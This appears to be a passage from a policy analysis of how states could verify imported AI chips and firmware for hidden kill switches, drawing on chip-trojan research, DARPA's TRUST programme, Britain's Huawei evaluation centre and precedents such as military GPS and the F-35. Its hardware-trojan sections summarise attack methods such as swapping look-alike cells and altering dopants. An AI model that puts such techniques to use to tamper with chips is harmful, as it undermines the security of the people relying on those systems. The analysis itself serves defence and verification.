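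Dust caused some of the false alarms, and Ruhr University Bochum says a single speck could hide a whole row of cells on the 28 nm chip. The team expected a clean room and a specialised microscope to help. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) re-examined the same images in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* and found that better pictures would solve only part of the problem. Their improved method caught all 40 changes, but they also found cells that do different things yet look the same from the back of the chip, including five pairs at 28 nm. Most of these look-alikes are opposites, such as a cell that passes a signal on unchanged and a cell that reverses it.

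To show why this matters, Dorschel and colleagues swapped two such cells in the 28 nm design of a small processor. The altered design, which they didn't manufacture, treated every program as if it had full privileges. This attack would become obvious once a program tried to do something forbidden. A stealthier version would need more swaps and a trigger. They predict that look-alike cells will become more common in newer generations. A designer can avoid the nine cell types involved by using only 0.013% more chip area, but a foreign buyer would have to persuade the supplier to do so.

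An attacker can also alter a chip without changing the shape of its circuit. In 2013 Becker's team proposed changing the dopant in existing transistors, the material added to silicon to control how it conducts. Threatpost's *Researchers develop undetectable hardware trojans* reports that they tried this on the design of Intel's random number generator. An attacker who can predict a chip's random numbers may be able to guess the encryption keys made from them. The team said that the trojan would resist "fine-grain optical inspection" and comparison with golden chips. *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues, 2014) showed that an electron microscope can reveal such changes, though inspectors might need up to 16 times as many images as for a layer of wiring. Yang and colleagues add that dopant changes leave little room for a sophisticated trigger, so functional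 testing is more likely to find them.

The smallest chip in Puschner and colleagues' images is several generations behind the H100, which TSMC makes with a 4 nm process. Some of the evidence for newer generations comes from design exercises. In *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, four teams totalling 23 chip designers tried to protect 7 nm layouts against a red team of three. Even the most heavily optimised layouts still had some weaknesses an attacker could exploit.

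X-rays could in principle let a buyer inspect every chip without destroying any. In 2017, researchers used a Swiss synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces very intense X-rays, to reconstruct part of an Intel chip at a resolution of 15 nm, according to *SLS-2*. That part was only 10 micrometres across, and imaging a whole H100 would mean scanning about 10 million such regions. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) describes a laboratory machine that is much faster than its predecessor and can image features of 160 nm, still far too coarse for an AI chip's transistors. Packaging can also hinder inspection, because layered structures can obscure defects in CoWoS, the packaging Nvidia uses for its AI chips, according to *Design Guidelines for In-line X-ray Inspection in Advanced Packaging Technology* (2026).

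### When the designer is the suspect

Puschner and Dorschel both assume that the original design has no hidden functions. Nvidia can reasonably assume this when it checks TSMC's work, but the assumption doesn't suit an ally that worries about Nvidia, or about an American agency with influence over Nvidia, because a hidden function in the official design would match the layout.

The US military faced both problems when it started to rely on chips from foreign factories. In 2006 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set up a programme called TRUST to develop ways of checking them. DARPA's *TRUST* explains that the programme counted any change to a chip as a warning sign, whether or not it looked malicious. Dean Collins, deputy director of the DARPA office in charge, said in *DARPA “TRUST in IC’s” Effort* (2007) that reverse engineering "cannot be relied upon to detect undesired IC alterations".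 In Defense One's *Building trust into integrated circuits* (2008), he said that 1,000 extra transistors could do "very interesting things" and would probably go unnoticed among a billion.

*Metrics for TRUST in Integrated Circuits* (Wilt, Meitzler and DeVale, 2008) lists the first-phase goals of DARPA's TRUST programme. A team had 480 hours to check a chip of 100,000 transistors and could wrongly flag at most one transistor in 1,000. It had to find 90% of the altered transistors when checking for tampering at the factory, but only 80% when checking for tampering in the design of a custom chip. DARPA planned to tighten these goals in two later phases. An H100 has 800,000 times as many transistors as those first test chips, so the same error rate would allow up to 80 million false alarms.

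DARPA probably set a lower goal for designs because they are harder to check. Collins (2008) explains in *Trust in Integrated Circuits* that commercial design tools check that a chip has every function in its specification, but generally don't look for added functions. Wilt and colleagues also reject past good behaviour as proof, because an adversary may hold back until the benefit outweighs the risk of exposure. By that standard, Nvidia's statement that its chips contain no kill switches would not satisfy a defence ministry, even if every chip so far had been clean.

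AI has recently made design files easier to search. *TrojanLoC* (2025) uses language models to find trojans in a chip's source code, the text from which engineers generate the circuit. *Demystifying Gate-Level Localization of RTL Trojans* (2026) looks for such trojans in the netlist, the list of a chip's gates and connections, without needing a golden chip. In *ADVERSARIAL*, Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband (2026) describe existing methods as impractical for chips with hundreds of millions to tens of billions of gates. The running time of their own machine-learning method grows roughly in proportion to the number of connections, and the method clearly separated trojans from ordinary circuitry in large benchmark designs. These results are promising, but a state that wanted to hide a trojan could first test it against the same tools.

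These tools still need the supplier's files. The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, heard that suppliers of embedded systems rarely give even the Pentagon their design documentation, because they regard it as intellectual property. A foreign ministry could expect less, although Britain did obtain unusual access to Huawei's products through an evaluation centre. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that "extensive design disclosures" together with hardware checks might deal with untrusted designers and manufacturers. Scher and Thiergart propose that international inspectors review AI chip designs and then check a few randomly chosen chips against those designs.

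Without the files, a state would have to work out what a chip does from the chip itself. DARPA funded research on this in its IRIS program, which followed its TRUST program. USC Viterbi's *Good Chip, Bad Chip, Evil Chip* (2011) reports that one team was to supply about ten test designs over three years. Even if a state recovered the complete circuit of an H100, it would have to decide which functions belonged there. For example, a circuit that slows the chip when it overheats is normal, but it could also slow the chip on command.

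### How many chips to destroy

Since a buyer can't use a chip after imaging it this way, *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) recommends combining destructive imaging with random selection. Suppose an attacker has altered 1% of a large batch, and the buyer picks 300 chips at random and destroys them. The chance that the sample includes at least one altered chip is:

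1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

The buyer must choose the test chips itself, after delivery, or the supplier could send clean chips for inspection. If the attacker has altered only 0.1% of the batch, the buyer must destroy about 3,000 chips instead of 300 for the same confidence. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, that would raise the cost from $9 million to $90 million.

If the inspectors recognise an altered chip only half the time, the probability of finding at least one among 300 chips falls to 78% (1 − 0.995³⁰⁰). If the attacker has used cells that look identical under the microscope, the probability falls to zero, and destroying more chips doesn't raise it.

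Imaging the chips would probably be a bigger obstacle than their price. An H100 covers about 814 square millimetres. At the speed Puschner and colleagues achieved on their 28 nm chip, one microscope would need about three and a half years to image one H100, and the whole sample would take more than 1,000 microscope-years. The H100's smaller features would also require sharper images, and halving the pixel width would quadruple the number of pixels. A purpose-built laboratory would be much faster but would probably still have to choose which parts of each chip to examine. Imaging 1% of each chip, such as the root of trust and the circuits that load firmware, would take about ten microscope-years at the 28 nm speed. A state with 20 microscopes could finish that in six months, but it would miss a trojan anywhere else on the chip.

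If the supplier has put the hidden function in every chip, the buyer needs to examine only one, but recognising the function is hard.

### Firmware that arrives after the inspection

A microscope shows the circuits on a chip, but not the firmware that the chip will load later. Suppose the buyer destroys 300 chips to inspect them and finds no hidden functions. The supplier then signs a firmware update that slows the chips after a certain date. As operators install it, the share of altered chips could rise from zero to 100% in a few days with no change to the hardware.

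Collins saw a similar problem in 2008 with FPGAs, chips that users can reconfigure after manufacture. An FPGA could contain "private" functions that the vendor didn't reveal to ordinary users, and someone could reprogram it in the field. DARPA therefore wanted a way to check, without relying on the vendor, that nobody had modified the configuration. A buyer of AI chips needs the same assurance about their firmware.

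A buyer has some defences against a malicious update that it lacks against a trojan in the silicon. It can try the update on an isolated machine first, keep a copy, and use attestation to confirm that all its chips run the same version. But a test can miss a rare trigger in software as easily as in hardware. The update might also act only on chips with certain identities, so a university could run it safely for months before the same update stopped a ministry's cluster. To rule this out, the buyer would need the source code, a way to confirm that the signed firmware came from that code, and enough time to study every update. Whether the buyer could also veto an update depends on what the supplier agrees to.

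A supplier that can add an off switch through a firmware update has little need for a hardware trojan, and such an update is easier to pass off as a mistake. Trojans are probably more useful to someone who can't sign firmware, such as a corrupt factory employee or a foreign intelligence service. They would also appeal to a supplier that expected its customers to refuse updates.

### What a well-funded state could establish

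How much a state could learn about an AI chip with tens of billions of transistors depends more on what the supplier provides than on the state's budget.

| What the state has | What it could establish | What might still escape |
|---|---|---|
| Chips only | The chips meet their specification and behave alike | A rare trigger, or a function present in every chip |
| Chips and layout | The factory built the inspected areas as drawn | Look-alike cells, or a function in the official design |
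| Chips, layout and design source code | The design probably contains no trojan of a known kind | A new kind of trojan, or one that resembles a normal feature |
| All of these and the firmware source code | What the current firmware is likely to do | A later update |

With the layout, a state could check one whole H100. Fifty microscopes could image it in less than a month at the speed achieved on a 28 nm chip. If the H100 had about 10 billion cells (roughly eight transistors each), the 28 nm false alarm rate would produce about 2.5 million false alarms. Reviewing them at one minute each would take analysts about 20 person-years, though better software could remove many of them. The check would provide good evidence of whether the factory followed the layout on that one chip, but very little about Nvidia's intentions.

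A buyer would have a much better chance of checking a small, separate security chip, such as the open-source guarantee processor in the FlexHEG proposal. If its circuit covered one square millimetre at 28 nm, one microscope could image it in about a day and a half, and five could image a sample of 300 in three months. The buyer could compare the images with the published design, and the designers could leave out the look-alike cells from the start. A ministry could then be fairly confident that the chip enforcing the agreed rules matched its published design, though the check would not show whether the AI chip next to it had hidden functions.

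## How states have assured themselves of electronics they do not control

A state that can't check a finished chip can try to control who makes it, as the United States has done since 2004. It can also insist on seeing the supplier's designs and code, as Britain did with Huawei for about a decade.

### The American Trusted Foundry programme

A trusted foundry is a chip factory that a government has vetted to make parts for its sensitive systems. In the early 2000s chip production was moving to Asia, and the Pentagon feared that adversaries could use foreign factories to insert malicious functions or steal classified designs. Paul Wolfowitz, then deputy defence secretary, called in 2003 for a strategy to secure trusted chips for weapons, intelligence and communications, according to the Potomac Institute's *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (2025). In 2004 the Pentagon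 and the National Security Agency set up the Trusted Foundry Program, and the Pentagon signed a ten-year contract with IBM.

In *Trusted Defense Microelectronics*, Mak (2015) explained to Congress how the Pentagon decides whether to trust a supplier. Mak was testifying for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending. The Pentagon assesses the supplier's people and processes, and requires security clearances for its site and staff. By August 2014 the Pentagon had accredited 64 suppliers. Only 15 besides IBM could manufacture chips, and only IBM offered the advanced technology that the Pentagon needed, so defence contractors made little use of the rest.

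The programme also covers design, packaging and testing, as the Potomac Institute points out. But it mainly protects designs that the Pentagon and its contractors already trust, so a German ministry that distrusted Nvidia's designs would gain little from having the chips made in a vetted factory.

The trusted plants also fell well behind commercial ones. In 2015 GAO still counted any chip with features of 90 nm or smaller as leading-edge, although Intel was already selling 14 nm chips. GlobalFoundries, which took over IBM's plants that year, gave up developing 7 nm chips in 2018, so it can't make chips as advanced as the 4 nm H100.

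An advanced plant of its own would have cost the Pentagon several billion dollars to build and up to several billion more each year to run. The Pentagon instead pays for access to commercial plants. Its current contract, signed with GlobalFoundries in September 2023, has a ceiling of $3.1 billion over ten years, or an average of $310 million a year, according to GlobalFoundries (2023). The first award was only $17.3 million.

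Orders of this size gave the Pentagon little influence over IBM. In October 2014 IBM announced that it would hand its chip plants to GlobalFoundries, owned by an Abu Dhabi state investment company, and pay it $1.5 billion to take them. US regulators approved the deal, which closed in July 2015. GAO found that the Pentagon had no near-term alternative, because its strategy had covered tampering and leaks but not the loss of its only source of advanced chips. The Potomac Institute warned that there was "no plan in place". At a US House hearing, a member said many on the committee doubted that the Pentagon could stay ahead in the most advanced chips.

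The Pentagon kept using the plants anyway. The 2023 contract is the third ten-year deal in a row, and the accredited plants are in New York and Vermont, according to GlobalFoundries' *From Fab to the Field*. So the United States accepted a foreign owner for a supplier of some of its most sensitive chips. But the factories stayed under American law, with staff who held American security clearances, and the sale gave Abu Dhabi no right to monitor or stop a finished chip.

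### Measuring commercial chips

*Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (National Academies, 2024) describes control of AI technology and its supply chain as a significant advantage in future conflicts. Yet neither the Pentagon nor its contractors can afford to maintain their own advanced chip plants, and the report adds that leading chip companies don't seek defence business and sometimes avoid it. The American military therefore has little bargaining power with American chipmakers, and a European ministry probably has less.

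The Pentagon has therefore tried to use ordinary commercial production. Under a programme called Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance, engineers use evidence from a chip's design, manufacture and testing to estimate the risk of tampering. Not all of the factory's staff need security clearances.

Congress ordered a review of this approach, and the Air Force published it in August 2023. Aviation Today's *Mitigating Risks in the Commercial Microelectronics Supply Chain* (2023) reports that an independent panel of 27 experts kept the Trusted Foundry as one of three main strategies because it protects classified information from disclosure. That makes sense, since measurements can show that a chip is probably clean but can't undo the leak of a secret design.

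Washington is also paying for a new domestic source of advanced chips for its military and intelligence agencies. In September 2024 it awarded Intel up to $3 billion for the project, called Secure Enclave. In August 2025 it used that funding to pay for part of a nearly 10% stake in Intel. The United States has the world's largest military budget and has spent more than 20 years trying to secure a trusted source of its most advanced chips, so few allies could expect to manage it alone.

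### European programmes

Germany has spent much less and concentrated on research. *Vertrauenswürdige Elektronik* (2021), a brochure from the research ministry (BMBF), presents ten projects on trustworthy chip design, manufacture and testing. Eight of them had a combined budget of about €44 million, roughly a tenth of the cost of designing one leading AI chip.

One project set out to build an open-source security processor with open-source design tools, so that outsiders could verify the result. FlexHEG's guarantee processor would need something similar. Another project, which included GlobalFoundries' Dresden subsidiary, worked on transistors that hide a circuit's function from outsiders. These would protect German designs from being copied, but if foreign suppliers adopted them, German inspectors would find it harder to work out what an imported chip does.

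*Referenzpapier Vertrauenswürdige Elektronik* (Heyszl, Sigl and colleagues, 2022), written for the same ministry, defines trustworthy electronics as hardware that is reliable and does exactly what a known and complete specification describes. The hardware must contain no function that someone could use as a back door, even if the function has another official purpose. It must also resist attacks that change its behaviour without the owner's consent.

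A documented location check might meet this definition. An off switch intended for smuggled chips probably wouldn't, because someone could also use it to stop a lawful owner's chips. The supplier's power to change firmware after the sale would be a problem too, unless the owner could refuse the changes.

For Heyszl and colleagues, technological sovereignty includes a country being able to verify for itself that imported electronics are trustworthy enough, and it doesn't require Germany to make its own chips. This fits the view that allies would accept foreign mechanisms they could check. But Heyszl and colleagues also include being able to obtain chips at any time and in any quantity, which inspection can't ensure.

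European defence projects put more weight on home production. The EXCEED project aimed to create a European supply chain for reconfigurable military chips. The European Defence Agency's *trustEd and fleXible system-on-Chip for EuropEan Defence applications (EXCEED)* lists 19 participants from seven countries and an EU grant of roughly €12 million over 54 months from October 2020. Synelixis, a participant, says the chip's security design had to suit both EU classified information and individual countries' requirements, with the chip manufactured in a trusted environment in Europe. The European Commission's *EPICURE* (2023) describes a separate project that is developing chip packaging and testing for European defence.

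A newer EU defence programme requires at least 65% of the cost of a funded system's components to come from the EU or designated partner countries, according to IBS Electronics' *EU Approves €1.5 Billion EDIP to Strengthen Defense Manufacturing*. An American AI chip could still fall within the remaining 35%.

Allies don't appear to have any general arrangement for accepting one another's trusted chip suppliers. American accreditation depends on American clearances, and GlobalFoundries' accredited plants are both in the United States, although the company also has a large one in Dresden. EXCEED's goals included a trusted European factory, even though the Pentagon had been accrediting American ones for years. About 30 countries recognise one another's Common Criteria certificates, which cover the security of commercial products, but generally only up to a fairly low level of scrutiny. If Germany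 approved an Nvidia chip after a thorough inspection, Japan would probably want to repeat the inspection or to have taken part in it from the start.

### Britain's inspection of Huawei

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010. Huawei owned it, but its staff of about 40 needed the same security clearance as members of Britain's intelligence services. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, directed the work. Every year, Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters.

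HCSEC's analysts could read Huawei's source code and test its equipment on copies of British operators' networks. The NCSC wanted them to evaluate every relevant product at least once every two years, and on average they did.

HCSEC's hardest task was to show that the equipment ran software built from the source code its inspectors had read. Programmers write source code, which software tools turn into the binary that the equipment runs. An inspector could therefore find nothing wrong in the source code while the network ran a binary built from different code. To rule this out, HCSEC tried to build each product's binary from the source code and compare it with Huawei's version.

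A well-managed company can make this comparison easy, but Huawei couldn't. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019) describes build computers that still contained leftovers from earlier work, and outdated tools that didn't always produce the same output from the same input. HCSEC got a repeatable build of one broadband product, but no British operator could install it because it didn't work with the rest of their equipment.

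HCSEC had matched eight product builds by the end of 2019, nine years after it opened. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020), each match was still a "bespoke project", and the NCSC doubted that Huawei could sustain the work. Huawei had also supplied four British operators with five versions of its 5G base station, and HCSEC had to analyse each version separately.

The HCSEC Oversight Board, which included British officials, telecoms operators and a Huawei executive, reported every year on whether this work was enough. Its *2016 Annual Report* (2016) described the risks as "sufficiently mitigated". In 2018 the board lowered this to "only limited assurance", as Computing's *Government report warns of security risks posed by Huawei hardware* reported. The board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) noted good progress on particular defects but no general improvement in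 quality.

| Report | Products evaluated in the previous year | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 27 | Only limited assurance |
| 2019 | 39 | Limited assurance, no material progress |
| 2020 | 42 | Limited assurance, limited progress |
| 2021 | 24 | No overall improvement in quality |

HCSEC reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to operators in 2018 and significantly more in 2019. Many were basic mistakes, such as default passwords and weak encryption. The NCSC didn't believe that the Chinese state had caused them. Huawei (2019) said that the 2019 report confirmed its equipment had no back doors, but the board had not said that. HCSEC could hardly have ruled out one deliberate flaw among hundreds that looked accidental.

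HCSEC's findings were much more informative than those of an ordinary audit. *NESAS Audit Report* (Araby, Paramatmuni and Jiang, 2021) describes a four-day audit in April 2021 of how Huawei developed its 4G and 5G base stations, under a scheme run by the mobile industry's trade body. The auditors rated Huawei compliant on source code review, control of its build computers and security testing. Two months later the Oversight Board reported that Huawei's products still fell short of the quality the NCSC expected. Huawei may have had good procedures on paper by then, but HCSEC examined what those procedures produced.

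Britain could also make Huawei fix problems in its equipment. In 2019 HCSEC found critical flaws in broadband equipment, and the NCSC required Huawei to rewrite the code. One flaw that year was so serious that Britain withheld the full details from Huawei until operators had protected their networks. By the end of 2020, Huawei and the operators had updated or replaced about half of the circuit boards that ran an outdated operating system, and almost another quarter had reached the end of their supported life.

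This influence had limits. In 2020, a contractual matter restricted which products the NCSC could choose to inspect, and the board insisted that nothing should constrain that choice. Huawei also missed the agreed delivery dates for six of the nine hardware items that HCSEC requested that year, though the board found that the delays did no harm.

### Why Britain excluded Huawei anyway

In January 2020, after two years of "limited assurance", Britain restricted Huawei's role in its networks but didn't ban it. The NCSC still thought HCSEC's work made the remaining risk manageable. Six months later, the government banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment from the end of 2020 and ordered operators to remove their existing equipment by 2027.

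Between those two decisions, on 15 May 2020, Washington had tightened its sanctions. The NCSC explained that the new rule undermined inspection in two ways. Huawei could no longer send affected equipment, designs or binaries to HCSEC, because HCSEC belonged to a company on the American sanctions list. Huawei would also have to redesign its products without American technology, using new and untested tools. The NCSC thought it would be extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to gain confidence in the redesigned products.

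Britain solved the first problem within months by moving HCSEC to a new company that was not on the list. The redesign was harder to deal with because the centre's years of experience were with products that Huawei could no longer make in the same way.

Fortune (2020) gave a political explanation, reporting that Britain had given in to pressure from the United States and many Conservative members of Parliament. The two accounts are compatible, since the sanctions were themselves a form of American pressure. The official explanation is fairly convincing, because HCSEC's findings had changed little since January while the sanctions had changed a great deal. But it's hard to know whether ministers would have held out if the technical advice had stayed the same.

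The NCSC would have preferred to exclude all of Huawei's redesigned equipment. It made an exception for fibre broadband because only one other established supplier existed, and depending entirely on that company seemed more dangerous than keeping Huawei for a while. It also decided against removing all existing equipment quickly, which it considered too risky.

The UK government expected even the narrower ban to cost up to $2.5 billion and delay 5G by two to three years. It made the ban legally binding on 35 operators in 2022 (UK government, *Huawei legal notices issued*, 2022). *EU push to remove Huawei, ZTE gear will cost 3 times official estimate* (Huang, 2026) gives an estimate of up to $46 billion for the European Union's current push to remove Chinese equipment. The estimate comes from the research arm of the mobile operators' trade body, which has a reason to make it high.

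### Inspecting Nvidia instead of Huawei

An ally could ask Nvidia for a similar centre. It would be most useful for firmware, because analysts with the source code could check each signed update against it. AI tools can now review code much faster than HCSEC's analysts could in 2019, so the volume of code is probably no longer the main obstacle. The buyer would still need to be able to reproduce Nvidia's builds from the source code, and it should ask for this before it buys the chips. Britain asked after Huawei's equipment was already in its networks, and ten years after HCSEC opened, it still could not routinely match the source code to the software Huawei shipped.

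A centre of this kind would depend on the US government's permission. American export controls cover technical data as well as chips, so Nvidia might need a licence to share its designs with foreign inspectors, and a later administration could withdraw that licence. The United States would have much more direct control over the inspection of an American company than it had over Britain's inspection of a Chinese one, which it still managed to disrupt.

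Inspection also would not guarantee supplies or show what Nvidia or Washington intended to do later. A poor inspection report might not stop an ally from buying, either. Britain kept Huawei's fibre equipment because it had only one good alternative, and buyers of advanced AI chips have few alternatives to Nvidia. Like Britain, they would probably limit where they used the chips, demand fixes and encourage other suppliers.

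Britain may soon have stronger powers to act on such a report. *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* (Martin, 2026) describes proposals from August to adapt the Huawei powers and extend them to data centres and other sectors. Ministers could order a company to stop buying from a supplier, or to disable or remove equipment already installed, without publicly naming the supplier. The powers would apply to American chips, though the proposals do not single them out.

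### Would Washington accept the same terms?

The United States would almost certainly refuse to put chips in its own sensitive systems if they reported to a foreign government. The Pentagon's trusted supplier strategy aims to exclude malicious functions and protect secrets, and a chip that sent its location to a server in Berlin would defeat the second aim. Huizenga's amendment already exempts chips inside the United States from reporting, even to an American agency.

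When IBM sold its plants to GlobalFoundries, the Pentagon accepted a foreign owner as long as the work stayed in the United States with people it had cleared. If a German ministry asked Nvidia for equivalent terms, it would want the servers that receive reports from its chips to be in Germany and run by German-cleared staff. Nvidia could probably provide that quite cheaply. The ministry would also want German-cleared staff to approve the chips' firmware. That would be harder, because one ally could then delay an update for everyone unless Nvidia maintained a separate German version.

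## Foreign-controlled electronics that allies accepted or refused

The Pentagon would almost certainly refuse a chip that reported to the German government, but allied armed forces have bought electronics under US control for decades. Allies have also rejected some American designs and spent billions of euros to avoid relying on others. These cases can be compared with AI chips on four points: who held the keys, what the supplier could see or stop, what the buyer could check, and what alternatives the buyer had.

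### Military GPS receivers

GPS satellites broadcast an open signal that anyone can use and an encrypted signal for the armed forces of the United States and selected allies. The encrypted signal is much harder to fake, but a receiver can use it only with a security module and a current American key. The Pentagon required a module called SAASM in every military receiver delivered after 1 October 2002, according to FlightGlobal. Older receivers used classified keys on paper tape, which was expensive to distribute. SAASM takes encrypted keys, which the Pentagon can send electronically. *GPS As a Key Distribution Platform* (Schneier, 2026) describes how the satellites can now broadcast new keys to receivers around the world.

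The United States issues the keys to the encrypted signal, so it could in principle cut an ally off by withholding them. The effect would be fairly mild, because a military receiver without a valid key still works as a civilian one. The ally's troops could still navigate, though an enemy could more easily feed their receivers false signals. The receivers also don't reveal their users' positions, because they only receive signals from the satellites and don't transmit.

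Washington learns more from the paperwork. The Defense Security Cooperation Agency (DSCA), which runs the Pentagon's arms sales, sets conditions that vary by country. DSCA's *LOA Note Regarding Authorized Release and Transfer of Global Positioning System* sorts friendly nations into four groups, and the Pentagon agrees the terms for three of them with their defence ministries. DSCA's *Security Assistance Management Manual (SAMM), E-Change 89*, which follows a 2006 policy with new group names, lists strict terms for buyers in "Country Group 3". These buyers:

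- may not repair the security devices and must return faulty or unwanted ones to the US government;
- must count their equipment at least once a year and report any loss or tampering;
- need written American consent to use the equipment in large missiles and drones;
- receive no design or manufacturing information.

Buyers in Groups 1 and 2 get a one-sentence authorisation instead of these terms, presumably because they have their own security agreements. NATO members signed their agreement in October 1993. DSCA explains that it let them buy receivers from companies, but the security devices inside had to come from the US government. The yearly count is close to the inventory option in Huizenga's June amendment, and the groups resemble its provision for varying the rules by region.

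Allies have accepted all this. BAE Systems alone has delivered SAASM products to more than 45 countries, according to a sponsored post in Breaking Defense (2025). In September 2020, Germany became the first foreign country to buy receivers for M-code, a newer encrypted US signal, through the US government's sales programme, SpaceNews reports. Europe had its own navigation satellites by then, so Germany had another signal available.

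The arrangement has also become more equal over time. Defense Daily's *U.S. Space Force Authorizes Loan of GPS M-Code Receiver Cards* describes a plan to lend receiver cards to Canada, France, Germany, South Korea and Britain so they could run their own tests. In September 2025 American officials presented an agreement that lets allies build military GPS equipment and share it with one another, according to Space Systems Command, the part of the US Space Force that buys satellites. The announcement doesn't mention sharing control over the keys.

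### India's long refusal to sign

The United States supplies its most secure radios and data links only to countries that sign an agreement to protect them. Its NATO partners usually have one, and so do Japan, South Korea and Australia, according to ThePrint. India resisted for years before signing the communications agreement, COMCASA, in September 2018, though it had signed agreements on classified information in 2002 and military logistics in 2016.

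India is a better guide than any NATO member to how friendly states that prize their independence might react, because it is not an American treaty ally and has bought many of its weapons from Russia. Indian critics feared that American equipment would let the United States track Indian ships and aircraft or listen to their communications, and that it would make India dependent on American suppliers. Foreign governments could raise similar objections to a chip that reports its location.

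India's refusal left it with communications systems that worked but were poorly suited to operating alongside American forces. The United States removed advanced communications equipment from the aircraft it sold to India and had to install temporary systems for joint exercises, according to the Heritage Foundation's *COMCASA*. The Indian Air Force flew its American C-130 and C-17 transports with Indian systems instead. Radio quality matters on the C-130 because the Air Force needs the aircraft to land special forces in hostile territory and stay in touch with them. Even after years of joint exercises, Indian and American forces could use only a limited set of features on an American military network, according to The Diplomat (2018).

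India signed the agreement only after the United States changed the standard text. Indian officials told The Hindu that the agreement gave India full access to the equipment, that there would be "no disruptions", and that nobody could share data from the systems without India's consent. The Heritage Foundation says the United States may not turn off the encrypted systems while the agreement is in force.

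These are roughly the promises a buyer of AI chips would want, which makes COMCASA the most useful precedent for a negotiated deal. It also has the weaknesses a sceptical buyer would expect. The text is secret, so the Indian public cannot check its government's account of the terms. The agreement allows termination on six months' notice, so if the United States can give that notice, its promise not to turn anything off may hold for only six months. Open's *A Bad Deal*, by an Indian critic of the agreement, calls the promises "paper assurances" and says India cannot enforce them.

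India kept other options open by ordering S-400 air defence missiles from Russia in October 2018, a month after signing COMCASA, despite American threats of sanctions. COMCASA is valid for ten years, so India must decide by September 2028 whether to renew it. Renewal would be much stronger evidence of acceptance than the original signing, because India now knows how the United States has behaved under the agreement.

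### Inspectors who count missiles

American arms sales also come with inspections. Since 1996 US law has required a programme to check that foreign governments use and guard American weapons as they promised. The checks are light for most equipment, but for sensitive items such as Stinger missiles and night-vision devices, American officials visit the storage sites and compare serial numbers with their records. The Defense Security Cooperation Agency also requires this "enhanced" monitoring for the encryption in weapons that connect to a network.

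India also resisted these inspections, then agreed to them in 2009 on the understanding that they would happen at times and places acceptable to New Delhi. Dozens of governments accept such visits. An ally that lets American officials count its missiles would find it hard to argue that counting GPUs infringes its sovereignty. But a defence ministry owns the missiles and escorts the inspectors itself, whereas an audit of a private data centre would bring foreign officials into a building that holds other people's data.

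The visits don't always happen. In January 2024 the Pentagon's inspector general reported that inventories were overdue for about $1 billion of the $1.7 billion of specially monitored equipment the United States had sent to Ukraine. A war zone is an extreme case, but the figure suggests audits depend heavily on having enough inspectors, and the Bureau of Industry and Security has very few.

### The F-35 without a kill switch

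Nineteen governments have agreed to buy the F-35, an American stealth fighter made by Lockheed Martin, according to the Congressional Research Service. Seven of the buyers share its development costs. The F-35 gives its supplier more power over an ally's armed forces than any other product discussed here, and TWZ's *You Don’t Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* explains how.

Lockheed keeps much of the technical data needed to repair the F-35. Many electronic units are sealed, and a buyer has to send them to approved facilities when they fail. A computer network called ALIS orders parts and loads each mission onto the aircraft, though a newer network called ODIN is replacing it. Before a flight, the F-35 needs mission data files, which describe enemy radars and missiles and help the pilot avoid them. Staff in the United States program and test these files for allies at the allies'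 expense, and American policy forbids allies from running independent tests outside the country. Britain asked for its own laboratory to reprogram the files, but the United States refused in 2009.

In March 2025 President Trump paused military aid to Ukraine, and European newspapers began asking whether Washington could switch off allied F-35s. Breaking Defense's *No, there’s no ‘kill switch’* (2025) reports that the Pentagon office that runs the programme replied, "There is no kill switch." Switzerland's defence ministry said that nobody could remotely control or block the aircraft. The Czech ministry said much the same, according to Lockheed Martin's *The F-35 Advantage*. Belgium's chief of defence was slightly more cautious, saying, "We have no indication that this is possible."

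The denials are probably true. American pilots fly the same aircraft, and an enemy could steal a remote shutdown mechanism and use it against them. But all three European governments had already chosen the F-35, so they had good reason to defend it, and they had little means of checking for such a mechanism. According to The Aviationist's *Dutch Defence Secretary Boldly Claims F-35 Software Could Be ‘Jailbroken’* (2026), the source code has more than 8 million lines, and only Britain and Israel come close to having access to it. Even Britain can be denied basic information. The Pentagon blocked publication of the 2026 edition of an annual report on F-35 production and modernisation, and Britain had not seen it by September, according to Allison's *Britain has not seen suppressed American F-35 report* (2026).

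The denials also did not address the bigger problem, which is allies' dependence on American support. Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security told Breaking Defense that allied F-35s would "quickly be hobbled" without American parts, maintenance and computer networks. They could still take off, but enemy air defences would be much more likely to shoot them down. Parts are scarce even when relations are good. Scanlon (2026) reports in *Only 1 in 4 F-35s is fully mission capable, GAO finds* that the share of F-35s able to perform all their missions fell to 25% in the 2025 fiscal year.

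The nearest equivalent for AI chips is a supplier that stops signing firmware updates. The chips would keep working, perhaps for years, while known security flaws built up. An ally would have time to negotiate or find replacements, which it would not have with an off switch.

A buyer might try to take over the software. In February 2026 the Dutch state secretary for defence, Gijs Tuinman, said that "you can jailbreak an F-35 just like an iPhone", according to TWZ's *F-35 software could be jailbreaked like an iPhone*. Tuinman gave no details. The Aviationist doubts that it would be easy, and notes that a country that tried it might lose access to official updates and would still need American parts. The owner of an AI chip would face an extra obstacle, because the chip runs only firmware signed by the supplier.

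Some buyers have won exceptions. Israel negotiated the right to install its own software, run its F-35s outside the American network and do major maintenance itself, though it still needs parts from abroad. Switzerland describes a smaller concession for its American air-to-air missiles in a statement that Lockheed Martin republished as *Switzerland Can Use the F-35A Independently*. The Swiss decide whether to accept each software upgrade, the missiles keep working if they decline, and an American team comes to Switzerland to install any upgrade they accept. A cautious buyer of AI chips would ask for nearly the same control over firmware.

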